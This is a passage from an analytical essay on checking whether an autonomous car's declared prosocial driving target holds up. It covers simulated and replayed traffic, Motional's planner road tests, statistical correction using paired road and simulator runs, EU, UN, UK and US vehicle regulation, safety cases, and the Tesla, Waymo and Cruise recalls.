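All seven traffic versions in such a shift test would still run in a simulator. Hu, Chang and Wang point out in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) that a policy can drive perfectly in simulation and fail on a real street because of small differences in sensor noise, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users. Koev's social reward depends on how much speed neighbouring cars lose, so a social test needs simulated drivers who react as people do when a car cuts them off or lets them through, whereas a test of braking distance mostly needs accurate vehicle dynamics.

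### How the simulated drivers react

The cross-traffic at Koev's intersection follows the intelligent driver model (IDM) mentioned earlier. In full, the formula uses a driver's speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead, and the speed Δv at which they are closing that gap:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, T the preferred time gap, s₀ the gap they leave when stationary, a their maximum acceleration and b their comfortable braking. The driver speeds up on an empty road and brakes when the gap becomes much smaller than the desired gap s*.

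Koev says that randomizing these settings gives the traffic "naturalistic behavioural diversity". The drivers differ in how much room they want, but they can't do anything the formula leaves out, such as edging forward to claim a gap, waving someone through or getting annoyed. The simulation has no pedestrians or cyclists, and the policy receives the other vehicles' positions and speeds without sensor error. The policy also makes only one decision per second, whereas two people approaching a junction can adjust to each other several times in that time.

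The formula covers only a vehicle ahead in the same lane. A simulated driver needs a separate rule for when to brake for a car coming from the side, and Koev's description of the intersection doesn't include one. An auditor would need to know this rule, because it determines how often the tested car forces someone to brake.

Even within the IDM, the same manoeuvre can receive very different social rewards depending on the time gap the other driver prefers. Suppose our car turns into another driver's lane at 4.5 m/s, 15 metres ahead of them, and they are travelling at their preferred speed of 9 m/s. Let s₀ be 2 metres, a 1.5 m/s² and b 2 m/s². A driver who prefers a gap of 1.5 seconds then brakes at 4.9 m/s², while one who prefers half a second brakes at only 2.2 m/s².

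The table also includes two reactions that the IDM would not produce here. We assume that the IDM drivers brake for one second, that our car makes this turn once per drive, and that our car otherwise averages 4 points of individual reward and 1 point of yielding bonus.

| Other driver's reaction | Speed lost per second | Disruption penalty | Measured angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, time gap of 1.5 seconds | 4.9 m/s | 0.99 | 0° |
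| IDM, time gap of 0.5 seconds | 2.2 m/s | 0.44 | 8° |
| Slows gently over several seconds | At most 1 m/s | 0 | 14° |
| Speeds up to close the gap, without a collision | None | 0 | 14° |

Our car does the same thing in all four cases. It gets a higher angle among drivers who follow closely, because they brake less when it cuts in. It gets the same angle whether the other driver tries to shut it out or calmly makes room.

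Human drivers may also react to courtesy differently from simulated ones. When our car stops for an IDM driver with a clear lane, that driver keeps going. A person may slow down too, unsure whether our car will stay stopped. If they slow down sharply enough, our car loses social reward even though it stopped to let them pass.

### Scoring simulated road users for realism

The self-driving company Waymo runs a public competition in simulating road users, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For features such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest road user, a program uses the 32 versions to estimate how probable the recorded behaviour was. If a driver braked in the recording and brakes in 24 of the versions, the estimated probability is about 75%. The program combines these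 estimates into a realism score between 0 and 1.

This is a much better check than asking whether the traffic looks natural, but a high score isn't enough to verify social behavior. Most recorded driving is uneventful. If one scene in 100 contains a driver being cut off, an entrant could get the reaction wrong in all of those scenes and lose at most about 0.01 points. The recordings also contain only what happened, so we can't use them to tell how the same driver would have reacted to a ruder car.

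An auditor could instead collect recordings in which one driver cut off another or let them through, and score the simulated drivers on those alone. The comparison should include when the other driver started braking, how hard they braked, and how often they refused to give way. Even if the simulator passed, its predictions would still be uncertain for manoeuvres that human drivers rarely attempt, and a learned policy may attempt some of them.

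### Replayed drivers cannot react

Many researchers replay recorded traffic instead of modelling other drivers. The policy controls the tested car, while every other vehicle repeats its recorded path. Researchers often call this a closed-loop test because the car's actions change its own later position, but it is not closed-loop for social behaviour because those actions never change what the other vehicles do.

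In replay, the other vehicles repeat recorded human movements and don't react to our car. If our car pulls out in front of a replayed neighbour, the neighbour drives into it, even if the real driver would have had plenty of time to brake. If they don't collide, the neighbour slows by the same amount whether our car waits or pushes in. Under Koev's reward, our car could therefore still earn the yielding bonus by slowing down, but it would lose no reward for a move that would make a real driver brake.

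Replay can also make a car look worse than it is. If the tested car drives slightly more slowly than the human did in the recording, the vehicle behind may hit it. Tomov and colleagues therefore treat rear collisions as a sign of slow driving, not danger. They also limit each scene in their first replayed set to 20 seconds so that the car cannot drift far from the recording.

Errors in a simulator can carry over into a policy trained in it. Tomov and colleagues warn that a policy trained with replayed traffic may become too cautious about being hit from behind, while one trained among simple reactive drivers may not guard against it at all. Koev trained his policies among simple reactive drivers, so they may have learned to rely on other drivers to brake.

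### Two planners that drove in Las Vegas

The closest road evidence for IRL comes from Motional's two planners. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, which usually generates 50 to 150 candidate paths along the lane, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter then removes any path that, if followed for one second, would leave the car unable to brake in time if the vehicles around it braked hard. A network trained by maximum entropy IRL picks the remaining path that is most like the expert's driving.

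Phan-Minh and colleagues removed scenes with lane changes from their recordings because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic. They then tested it on 3,000 replayed scenes of 10 seconds each. The collision rate was 0.1% with the filter and 0.3% without it, compared with 0.5% for a baseline car controlled by the IDM and 16.1% for one that kept a constant speed. The IDM car scored higher for comfort than DriveIRL, but its path was much further from the human driver's.

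On the Las Vegas Strip, DriveIRL without the filter drove the car for 8.8 of 11 miles. The safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where takeovers were mandatory. With the filter, DriveIRL drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and all takeovers were mandatory. Phan-Minh and colleagues report no road results for the two baselines, so we can't compare the ranking in simulation with one on the road.

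TreeIRL keeps DriveIRL's learned scoring but uses tree search to find candidate paths. The car can change its acceleration in one of five ways every half second, which allows about 150 billion sequences over eight seconds. The search runs for 400 iterations, concentrating on sequences that a hand-written reward favours, and passes 100 candidates to a scoring network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving.

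The search assumes that other vehicles will follow their predicted paths whatever the car does. This saves computing time, but it means the search cannot account for the fact that the car might force another vehicle to brake. The hand-written reward covers comfort, speed, collisions and clearance, but has no term for anyone else's progress.

Tomov and colleagues first compared TreeIRL with six other planners on 7,051 replayed scenes. They then tested the four most promising planners in 717 simulations that were more realistic and included the rest of the car's software, but still used replayed traffic. Finally, they tested those four on public roads. In the table, "tree search only" is TreeIRL without the learned scorer, and sharp braking means a sudden change in braking force above a fixed threshold. Lower is better for the simulated figures, which are averages per run, while higher is better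 for the road figures, which are miles per event.

| Planner | Simulated front collisions | Simulated sharp braking | Road miles | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per sharp braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIRL | 0.03 | 0.22 | 268.4 | 17.89 | 1.11 |
| Tree search only | 0.04 | 0.27 | 115.8 | 7.68 | 1.08 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.03 | 0.32 | 87.9 | 6.76 | 1.03 |
| DriveIRL | 0.05 | 0.18 | 64.3 | 1.43 | 0.43 |

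The total of more than 500 miles mentioned earlier covers all four planners, and TreeIRL itself drove about half of it.

### Did the simulated ranking hold?

The safety ranking was roughly the same in simulation and on the road. TreeIRL tied for first in simulation and came first on the road, while DriveIRL came last in both. But the gap between them was much larger on the road. DriveIRL had less than twice as many front collisions as TreeIRL in simulation, but on the road it needed a safety takeover more than 12 times as often per mile.

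Tomov and colleagues say TreeIRL is about two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL. That is true of takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, which DriveIRL needed every 2.6 miles and TreeIRL never needed in 268 miles. For all safety takeovers together, the factor is 12.5. Takeovers are also different from collisions, because a safety driver takes over when the car seems unsafe. When Tomov and colleagues simulated the takeovers again, they found that many would not have ended in a collision.

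DriveIRL ranked first on sharp braking in simulation but last on the road. Tomov and colleagues suggest that takeovers are the main reason, since a safety driver who takes over often brakes suddenly. Going by the table, DriveIRL had about 150 instances of sharp braking and 45 takeovers. If every takeover caused one instance, about 105 would remain, or one every 0.61 miles, and DriveIRL would still rank last.

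Results may also differ between road tests. In an earlier test of 40.8 miles with the same supporting software, DriveIRL braked sharply once every 1.57 miles, slightly better than once every 1.49 miles for tree search alone in the same round of tests. The order of the two planners was reversed in the later test, perhaps because the routes or the traffic differed. An auditor who compares the simulator with only one road test could blame the simulator for differences caused by the routes or traffic.

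Very short road tests are especially weak evidence. If DriveIRL with its filter needs a takeover every 6.76 miles on average, it would still complete 6.9 miles without one about 36% of the time. The takeover-free drive that Phan-Minh and colleagues report is therefore compatible with the much worse later result.

The results also depended on how braking was measured. The crew in the car flagged mild but uncomfortable braking about 20 times in DriveIRL's 64.3 miles, while a classifier that Tomov and colleagues had trained on human judgements of such braking flagged it once. By the crew's count, DriveIRL did far worse than TreeIRL, but by the classifier's it did far better. Courtesy is harder to define than comfortable braking, so an auditor who automates judgements of courtesy should expect at least as much disagreement with human judges.

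Tomov and colleagues also used simulation to choose which planners to test on the road. They dropped three of the seven after the first round, so nobody knows whether one of those three would have done better in real traffic than in replay. This was a reasonable way to save time and avoid danger, but the road results cannot reveal every mistake in the simulated ranking.

Neither planner had a declared social target. The crew judged safety, progress and comfort from inside the car, and no reported metric measured how hard nearby cars had to brake. Both planners controlled little more than the car's speed along its lane. The results therefore provide no evidence that a car with a 45° target keeps to it on busy streets.

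### Using paired runs to correct a simulation

The simulations and road drives in the Motional study involved different encounters, so the gap between their results reflects both simulator errors and differences in traffic. A tester can remove much of the differences in traffic by recording a road drive, recreating its starting situation in the simulator, and letting the same policy drive again among simulated people. The difference between the two results is an estimate of the simulator's error in that encounter.

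Tomov and colleagues paired runs in this way when they simulated the takeovers again, but only to find out whether a collision would have followed. The same idea can correct an average. The tester runs many simulated drives, which are cheap, and adds the average difference from a smaller number of pairs:

corrected average = average of all simulated drives + average of (road − simulation) over the pairs

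For example, suppose a policy averages a social return of 0.68 over 10,000 simulated drives, like the prosocial demonstrator in Koev's data. Suppose also that in 100 paired drives it averages 0.90 in the simulator and 0.30 on the road. The simulated return is too high by 0.60, and subtracting that from 0.68 gives a corrected average of 0.08. With an individual return of 4.88, the measured angle drops from 8° to 1°.

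Whether pairing improves precision depends on how well the simulator predicts each road result. If returns have the same standard deviation σ in both settings and correlation ρ, the difference between paired returns has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, this is 40% of the variance of a road drive. With the prosocial demonstrator's standard deviation of 6.75, the 100 pairs give a standard error of about 0.43. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would take about 240 road drives.

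At a correlation of 0.5, the pairs are no better than the road drives alone, and below that they are worse. The tester can avoid this by giving the simulated results a smaller weight, a technique called control variates. With the best weight, the remaining variance is σ²(1 − ρ²), so a weak simulator helps only a little but does no harm. At a correlation of 0.3, the tester would need about 9% fewer road drives.

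Even at a correlation of 0.8, the corrected angle in the example has a margin of about ±10°. The estimated error of 0.60 is also less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. A tester would need several hundred pairs to draw useful conclusions about a prosocial policy.

The correction for the simulator's error applies only to the policy and roads in the sample. In the Motional study, DriveIRL's braking looked the best of the four in simulation and the worst on the road, while TreeIRL's ranking improved on the road. An auditor who used the error measured for one to correct the results of the other would have made the estimate less accurate.

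### What it would take to measure the angle on the road

The correction requires the social return of a real drive. Koev acknowledges that he has tested his method only where a program can calculate both rewards from the simulator's state. On the road, the individual reward is fairly easy to calculate because the car already records its own speed, position and progress. For the social reward, the car must also track the speed of every neighbour.

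Small errors in those speeds matter because Koev's disruption penalty counts any loss above 1 metre per second, and gains do not offset losses. If each speed reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, a neighbour at constant speed will appear to lose more than 1 metre per second in about 8% of time steps. With two neighbours in range for ten seconds, false penalties would total about 0.4 points per drive, more than half of the prosocial demonstrator's average social return. Smoothing the readings would reduce the false penalties but might also hide real braking.

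It is harder to decide which losses of speed the car caused, because a neighbour may also brake for a red light, a cyclist or a turn. To isolate the car's effect, the auditor needs to know how the neighbour would have driven if the car had waited. Koev proposes learning the influence zone from "observed counterfactual interactions", but nobody observes the counterfactual in any one encounter.

A driver model can fill this gap. Wang and colleagues' courtesy score uses one that predicts the other driver's actions from their efficiency, comfort and safety, and leaves out safety when the first car is absent. The model also assumes that the other driver knows what the first car is about to do and simply responds, which poorly describes two people who are both trying to work out who will go first.

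Wang and colleagues tested their model by how well it reconstructed the path of the car whose courtesy they were measuring. Reconstructing that path well doesn't confirm the path imagined for the neighbour. If an auditor used the same driver model in the simulator and in the road analysis, the two angles could agree because they share a mistake.

The auditor could also compare encounters in which the car went with similar ones in which it waited. This can mislead, because the car doesn't choose at random. In an invented example, the car meets 100 distant neighbours and 100 close ones:

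| Neighbour | Times the car goes | Average penalty if it goes | Average penalty if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 80 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Close | 20 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Going adds 0.1 to the penalty when the neighbour is distant and 0.7 when it is close, or 0.4 on average over all 200 encounters. Subtracting the average penalty when the car waits (0.08) from the average when it goes (0.24) gives only 0.16, because the car usually goes when there is plenty of room. Comparing only encounters at similar distances fixes this example, but it would not correct for differences that the sensors miss, such as a driver who has already nodded to the passenger.

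To solve this, the car could choose at random between going and waiting when both are safe, and record what the neighbour does. Unnoticed nods would then be about equally common whether the car went or waited. The tester would calculate the disruption penalty for each encounter and subtract the average when the car waited from the average when it went. Red lights and sensor errors that affect both groups equally would cancel out. If the penalties had a standard deviation of 0.4, the tester could estimate the difference to within about 0.08 from 200 encounters in each group.

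A policy that samples its actions already does something similar. If it goes with a probability of 27% and the car records that number, the tester can weight the encounter by 1/0.27 if the car went and by 1/0.73 if it waited. This corrects for how the policy chooses between going and waiting, without a driver model. The method only works where both actions have a reasonable chance, so it fails if the car always takes its most probable action.

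These experiments would measure how much braking the car causes, whereas Koev's formula counts all braking nearby. The designer would have to change the declared target to match and retrain the policy. Otherwise, the angle from the road and the target angle would refer to two different social rewards.

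## What evidence would regulators accept?

Koev argues that documenting a target angle and checking it against a measured angle fits the direction of regulation. He cites the EU AI Act and two general standards, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

The two standards do little to support this argument. NIST's framework is voluntary, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a company could be certified and still sell a car that cuts people off. Rules written for vehicles matter much more. The main ones set requirements for how a car treats other people, though they don't require a social angle.

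### What the EU asks of a car at a junction

The most detailed requirements are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. It governs type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. It covers automated parking and fully automated vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas. An amendment that has applied since 24 March 2026 lifts the limit on the number of vehicles only for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

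The 2022 text requires the car to respond to pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users as well as vehicles, keep appropriate distances, and avoid disrupting traffic. Koev's social reward covers only vehicles, so even a perfect score would leave much of this list untested.

At junctions the regulation gives numbers. Drivers with right of way should not have to slow down for the automated car. If our car crosses anyway, the other driver's time to collision (the time until they reach the crossing point at their current speed) must stay above

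TTC = ρ + v / 2β

Here v is the other driver's speed, ρ is a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and β is a braking rate of 3 m/s². The time gap is just long enough for the driver to react and stop before the crossing point. At 9 metres per second, the gap is 3.0 seconds, or 27 metres.

Koev's social reward counts cross-traffic only within 20 metres. If the car pulls out when a driver with right of way is 25 metres away, it breaks the European limit, but that driver does not yet count as a neighbour. Once the driver is within 20 metres, the disruption penalty stays at zero if they decelerate at less than 1 m/s². The European limit applies unless there are more specific traffic rules, and a manufacturer may use other values if it can justify them.

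Above the limit, the regulation lets manufacturers choose a social target. One car could take every gap of 3.1 seconds while another waits for gaps of 5 seconds, and both would comply. Approval tests must also confirm that the car shows "reasonable cooperative and anticipatory behaviour", for instance when it merges in dense traffic. The test provisions don't define "reasonable" numerically, so a manufacturer could offer a social measure as part of its evidence. Koev's altruistic learner would still have trouble passing, because the same tests check that the car doesn't disrupt traffic.

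Another provision says that in an emergency the car may not put the lives of people outside it below those of people inside, which may rule out some targets. Koev's declared target subtracts 2 cos α for the car's own collision and 5 sin α for a collision it causes among its neighbours. The second penalty is smaller than the first at any angle below about 22°, and at 0° it is zero. The comparison is rough, since the rule concerns lives and the rewards count collisions, but a manufacturer would struggle to defend a 0° target.

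### Who does the checking

The manufacturer must document its design, the hazards it considered and its own test results, and declare that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The company also needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and handling risks. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, audits these procedures and spot-checks whether the documents match the vehicle.

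The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, some on a track and some on the road. The road tests include T-junctions and crossroads with and without traffic lights. The authority chooses the combinations of speeds and positions, which makes it harder for a developer to train a system specifically to pass the tests.

Regulators cannot grant approval based on computer simulation alone. All of Koev's evidence comes from simulation, so it would not be enough for approval even if every angle had matched.

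Road driving alone can't provide enough evidence either, as the RAND mileage figures showed. The regulation gives an indicative criterion of no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death.

Simulation therefore has to supply much of the missing evidence, and the regulation requires the manufacturer to show that its simulator is credible. The credibility assessment covers five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the purpose. For a social claim, accuracy and suitability are the hardest to show, because the simulated drivers have to react as people do. The paired road and simulator runs described earlier would be suitable evidence.

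Once the car is on sale, the manufacturer has to report on its safety in service. The car must record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and lane changes. It doesn't have to record how hard a neighbouring vehicle braked or how long it waited at a line itself, so an authority could not calculate a social angle from these records.

### The new United Nations rules

A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also involves countries outside that system, such as the United States.

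The UN Regulation is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the Regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The EU will probably add it to its approval system soon afterwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that the draft technical regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. The draft combines simulation, track tests and road tests, and lets authorities demand further tests if they doubt the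 evidence.

The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the manufacturer explain how it applies this standard and allows for national differences. The manufacturer could compare the car with a model driver or with good driving behaviour, and neither approach has priority. It would have to select and interpret any human driving data appropriately. A manufacturer that pooled egoistic and considerate drivers, as Koev did, would have to explain why the mixture represents careful driving.

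The rules also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic. The British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would make clear that a car may join from an on-ramp or wait at an unprotected turn even if others must adjust their speed. Koev's penalty has no such exception, so a car could lose social reward for a manoeuvre that regulators consider normal.

### Britain and the United States

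Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The government must publish a statement of safety principles designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. For each vehicle, a company designated as the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how it drives.

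"Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Like Koev's angle, this standard applies to behaviour over many drives, but it covers only offences, and much inconsiderate driving is legal. The details of the evidence required will depend on the principles and on regulations under the Act. In 2025 the government asked for views on the principles and said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

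In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and as of March 2026 no federal standard governed automated driving systems, according to Sidley. The road safety agency NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the draft as law.

Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. In principle, the measured angle meets this requirement well, because two laboratories using the same policy, traffic and formula should get nearly the same number. But as shown earlier, a poor policy can hit its target angle while a good one misses it, so a test based on the angle could be objective and still reject the better car.

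Most federal oversight of automated driving happens after a vehicle is on the road. Companies have to report certain crashes, and NHTSA investigates suspected defects and can require recalls. The evidence about social behaviour is often a video or a complaint from someone the car endangered.

### Does the EU AI Act apply?

Koev writes that the AI Act classifies autonomous vehicle systems as high-risk. This is broadly right but misleading about what follows from the classification.

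The EU AI Act's duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight don't apply directly to the carmaker, even though an automated driving system will usually count as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs an independent assessment. The laws on vehicle type approval are in Section B of that list, and Article 2(2) exempts products in that section from most of the Act.

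Those duties can still apply to cars indirectly, because Article 109 requires the Commission to take them into account when it writes new technical rules under the EU's general vehicle safety law, under which it also adopted Regulation 2022/1426. If carmakers ever have to document a social target, the duty will probably come from vehicle rules.

### A safety case for a considerate car

The UN rules centre on the safety case, which consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. A safety case for Koev's car might include the claim that it gives way to traffic with priority. The evidence would be a set of test drives in which it did, and the argument would be that these drives cover every kind of junction the car will meet. An auditor could accept the evidence and still reject the argument, perhaps because none of the tests included a junction with a parked van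 blocking the view.

The official safety case has to show freedom from unreasonable risk, so a claim about courtesy would go beyond it. Here is a sketch for the claim "this car behaves prosocially at intersections":

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence so far | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared target describes considerate driving | People who don't know the target agree with its scores | Two hand-written rewards | Human ratings; a reward that includes pedestrians and cyclists |
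| The policy pursues the target | No available policy scores much higher | Different targets produce different driving | Regret against a trained benchmark |
| The simulator predicts real reactions | Simulated drivers respond as people do | None | Paired road and simulator runs |
| The car is safe enough | It crashes no more often than a careful human | Collisions in 23% of simulated drives | A policy that crosses safely |
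| It stays considerate in service | The company would notice a change | None | Records of waiting times and neighbours' braking |

The measured angle belongs in the second row, where it is weaker evidence than regret. In the fourth row, the existing evidence counts against the claim, so more tests of the same policy won't help.

The main claim depends on all five supporting claims. An auditor who is 90% confident in each and treats them as independent would be only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% confident in the whole. A long safety case can therefore leave a lot of doubt even when each claim in it looks convincing.

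The first row would be the hardest to complete because people may disagree about what considerate driving is, and driving data can't resolve that disagreement. Developers can fill most of the other rows with more simulation, better training or road tests.

### Three recalls

A Tesla recall in the United States shows why it matters to separate a bad design from a failure to follow a good one. In January 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, a car did this only if it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and all the roads had low speed limits. The software worked as Tesla had designed it. Tesla removed the feature through a software update and reported no known crashes.

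These cars would have passed a test against their declared design. Regulation 2022/1426 defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent", and the rolling stop was intended. Koev's check would also miss the rolling stop, because his social reward is zero when no neighbours are around.

In the second case, by contrast, the cars' behaviour seems to have departed from a good design. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because they could pass school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Waymo presumably intended its cars to obey the law on school buses. It had already updated the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update, so a company can need several attempts to correct a car's behaviour even when it knows exactly what the car should do.

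Comparing behaviour with the design is the right kind of test for such a failure only if the design covers the situation. Koev's social reward has no term for children crossing, and a car could drive past a stationary bus without any disruption penalty because the bus can't be slowed down.

Cruise's November 2023 recall doesn't fit clearly into either group. In San Francisco, another car had struck a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The perception error was a departure from the design, and the rule itself looked reasonable because moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor bump. But a good design would also have required the car to make sure nobody was underneath it before moving.

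An auditor can't always identify the cause of a failure from the outside. A video of a robotaxi passing a school bus looks the same whether the designers forgot the rule, the cameras missed the lights or the network chose wrongly. A written target helps because it at least shows what the designers had decided. Koev is right about this advantage, which holds whether or not his angle is a good measurement.

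### Who should choose the target?

Under current rules, the manufacturer usually makes the first proposal. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, it defines the criteria for acceptable risk, and the authority decides whether they are good enough. Britain leaves more to elected politicians, since ministers have to consult on the safety principles and lay them before Parliament. None of these systems requires anyone to choose an angle, but each could be used to decide who has a say in that choice.

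Koev describes how interests diverge. Passengers may want a car that arrives sooner, while an operator has to answer to its passengers, the regulator and the public. A delivery company in a hurry has a reason to choose a low angle, since others bear much of the added risk. A manufacturer could sell an egoistic setting as a sporty driving mode. This worry is realistic, since Tesla offered rolling stops in driving profiles, including one called "Assertive".

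Koev suggests that insurers could charge more for egoistic cars because their higher collision rate would be known. His results don't yet support a higher premium, because most of the gap in collisions came from drives in which the prosocial car ran out of time before finishing.

He also proposes that a city could require a minimum angle. EU type approval would not necessarily prevent this, because member states keep the right to regulate how automated vehicles operate in traffic. But the city would also have to prescribe the two reward definitions, because the measured angle depends so heavily on them that a manufacturer free to choose them could meet almost any minimum.

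The earlier toy intersection suggests why passengers should not have the final say. A passenger in the first car prefers to go, because going earns the first driver 6 points and the second 2, while waiting earns them 4 and 6. But someone who is in each car half the time averages 4 points if the first car always goes and 5 if it always waits. Most people who use cars are in both positions at times, so they could favour a rule that each of them would want to break when in the first car.

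Other drivers also benefit from predictability. If one company's cars wait and another's push in, a driver who can't tell them apart has to be ready for both. This is a reason to keep the permitted range of targets narrow within a city, even if several targets would be acceptable on their own.

The averaging argument works for people who take turns, but not for pedestrians who never ride in a car. They gain nothing from an egoistic car's speed and are much more likely to be hurt by it. The same is true of many children and of people who can't afford the service. Because these people are not the manufacturer's customers, a public authority has to represent them when it sets the safety limits and defines the social reward. Operators could then choose a target within the permitted range, and passengers could choose things that mainly affect themselves, such as the route or how gently the car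 accelerates.
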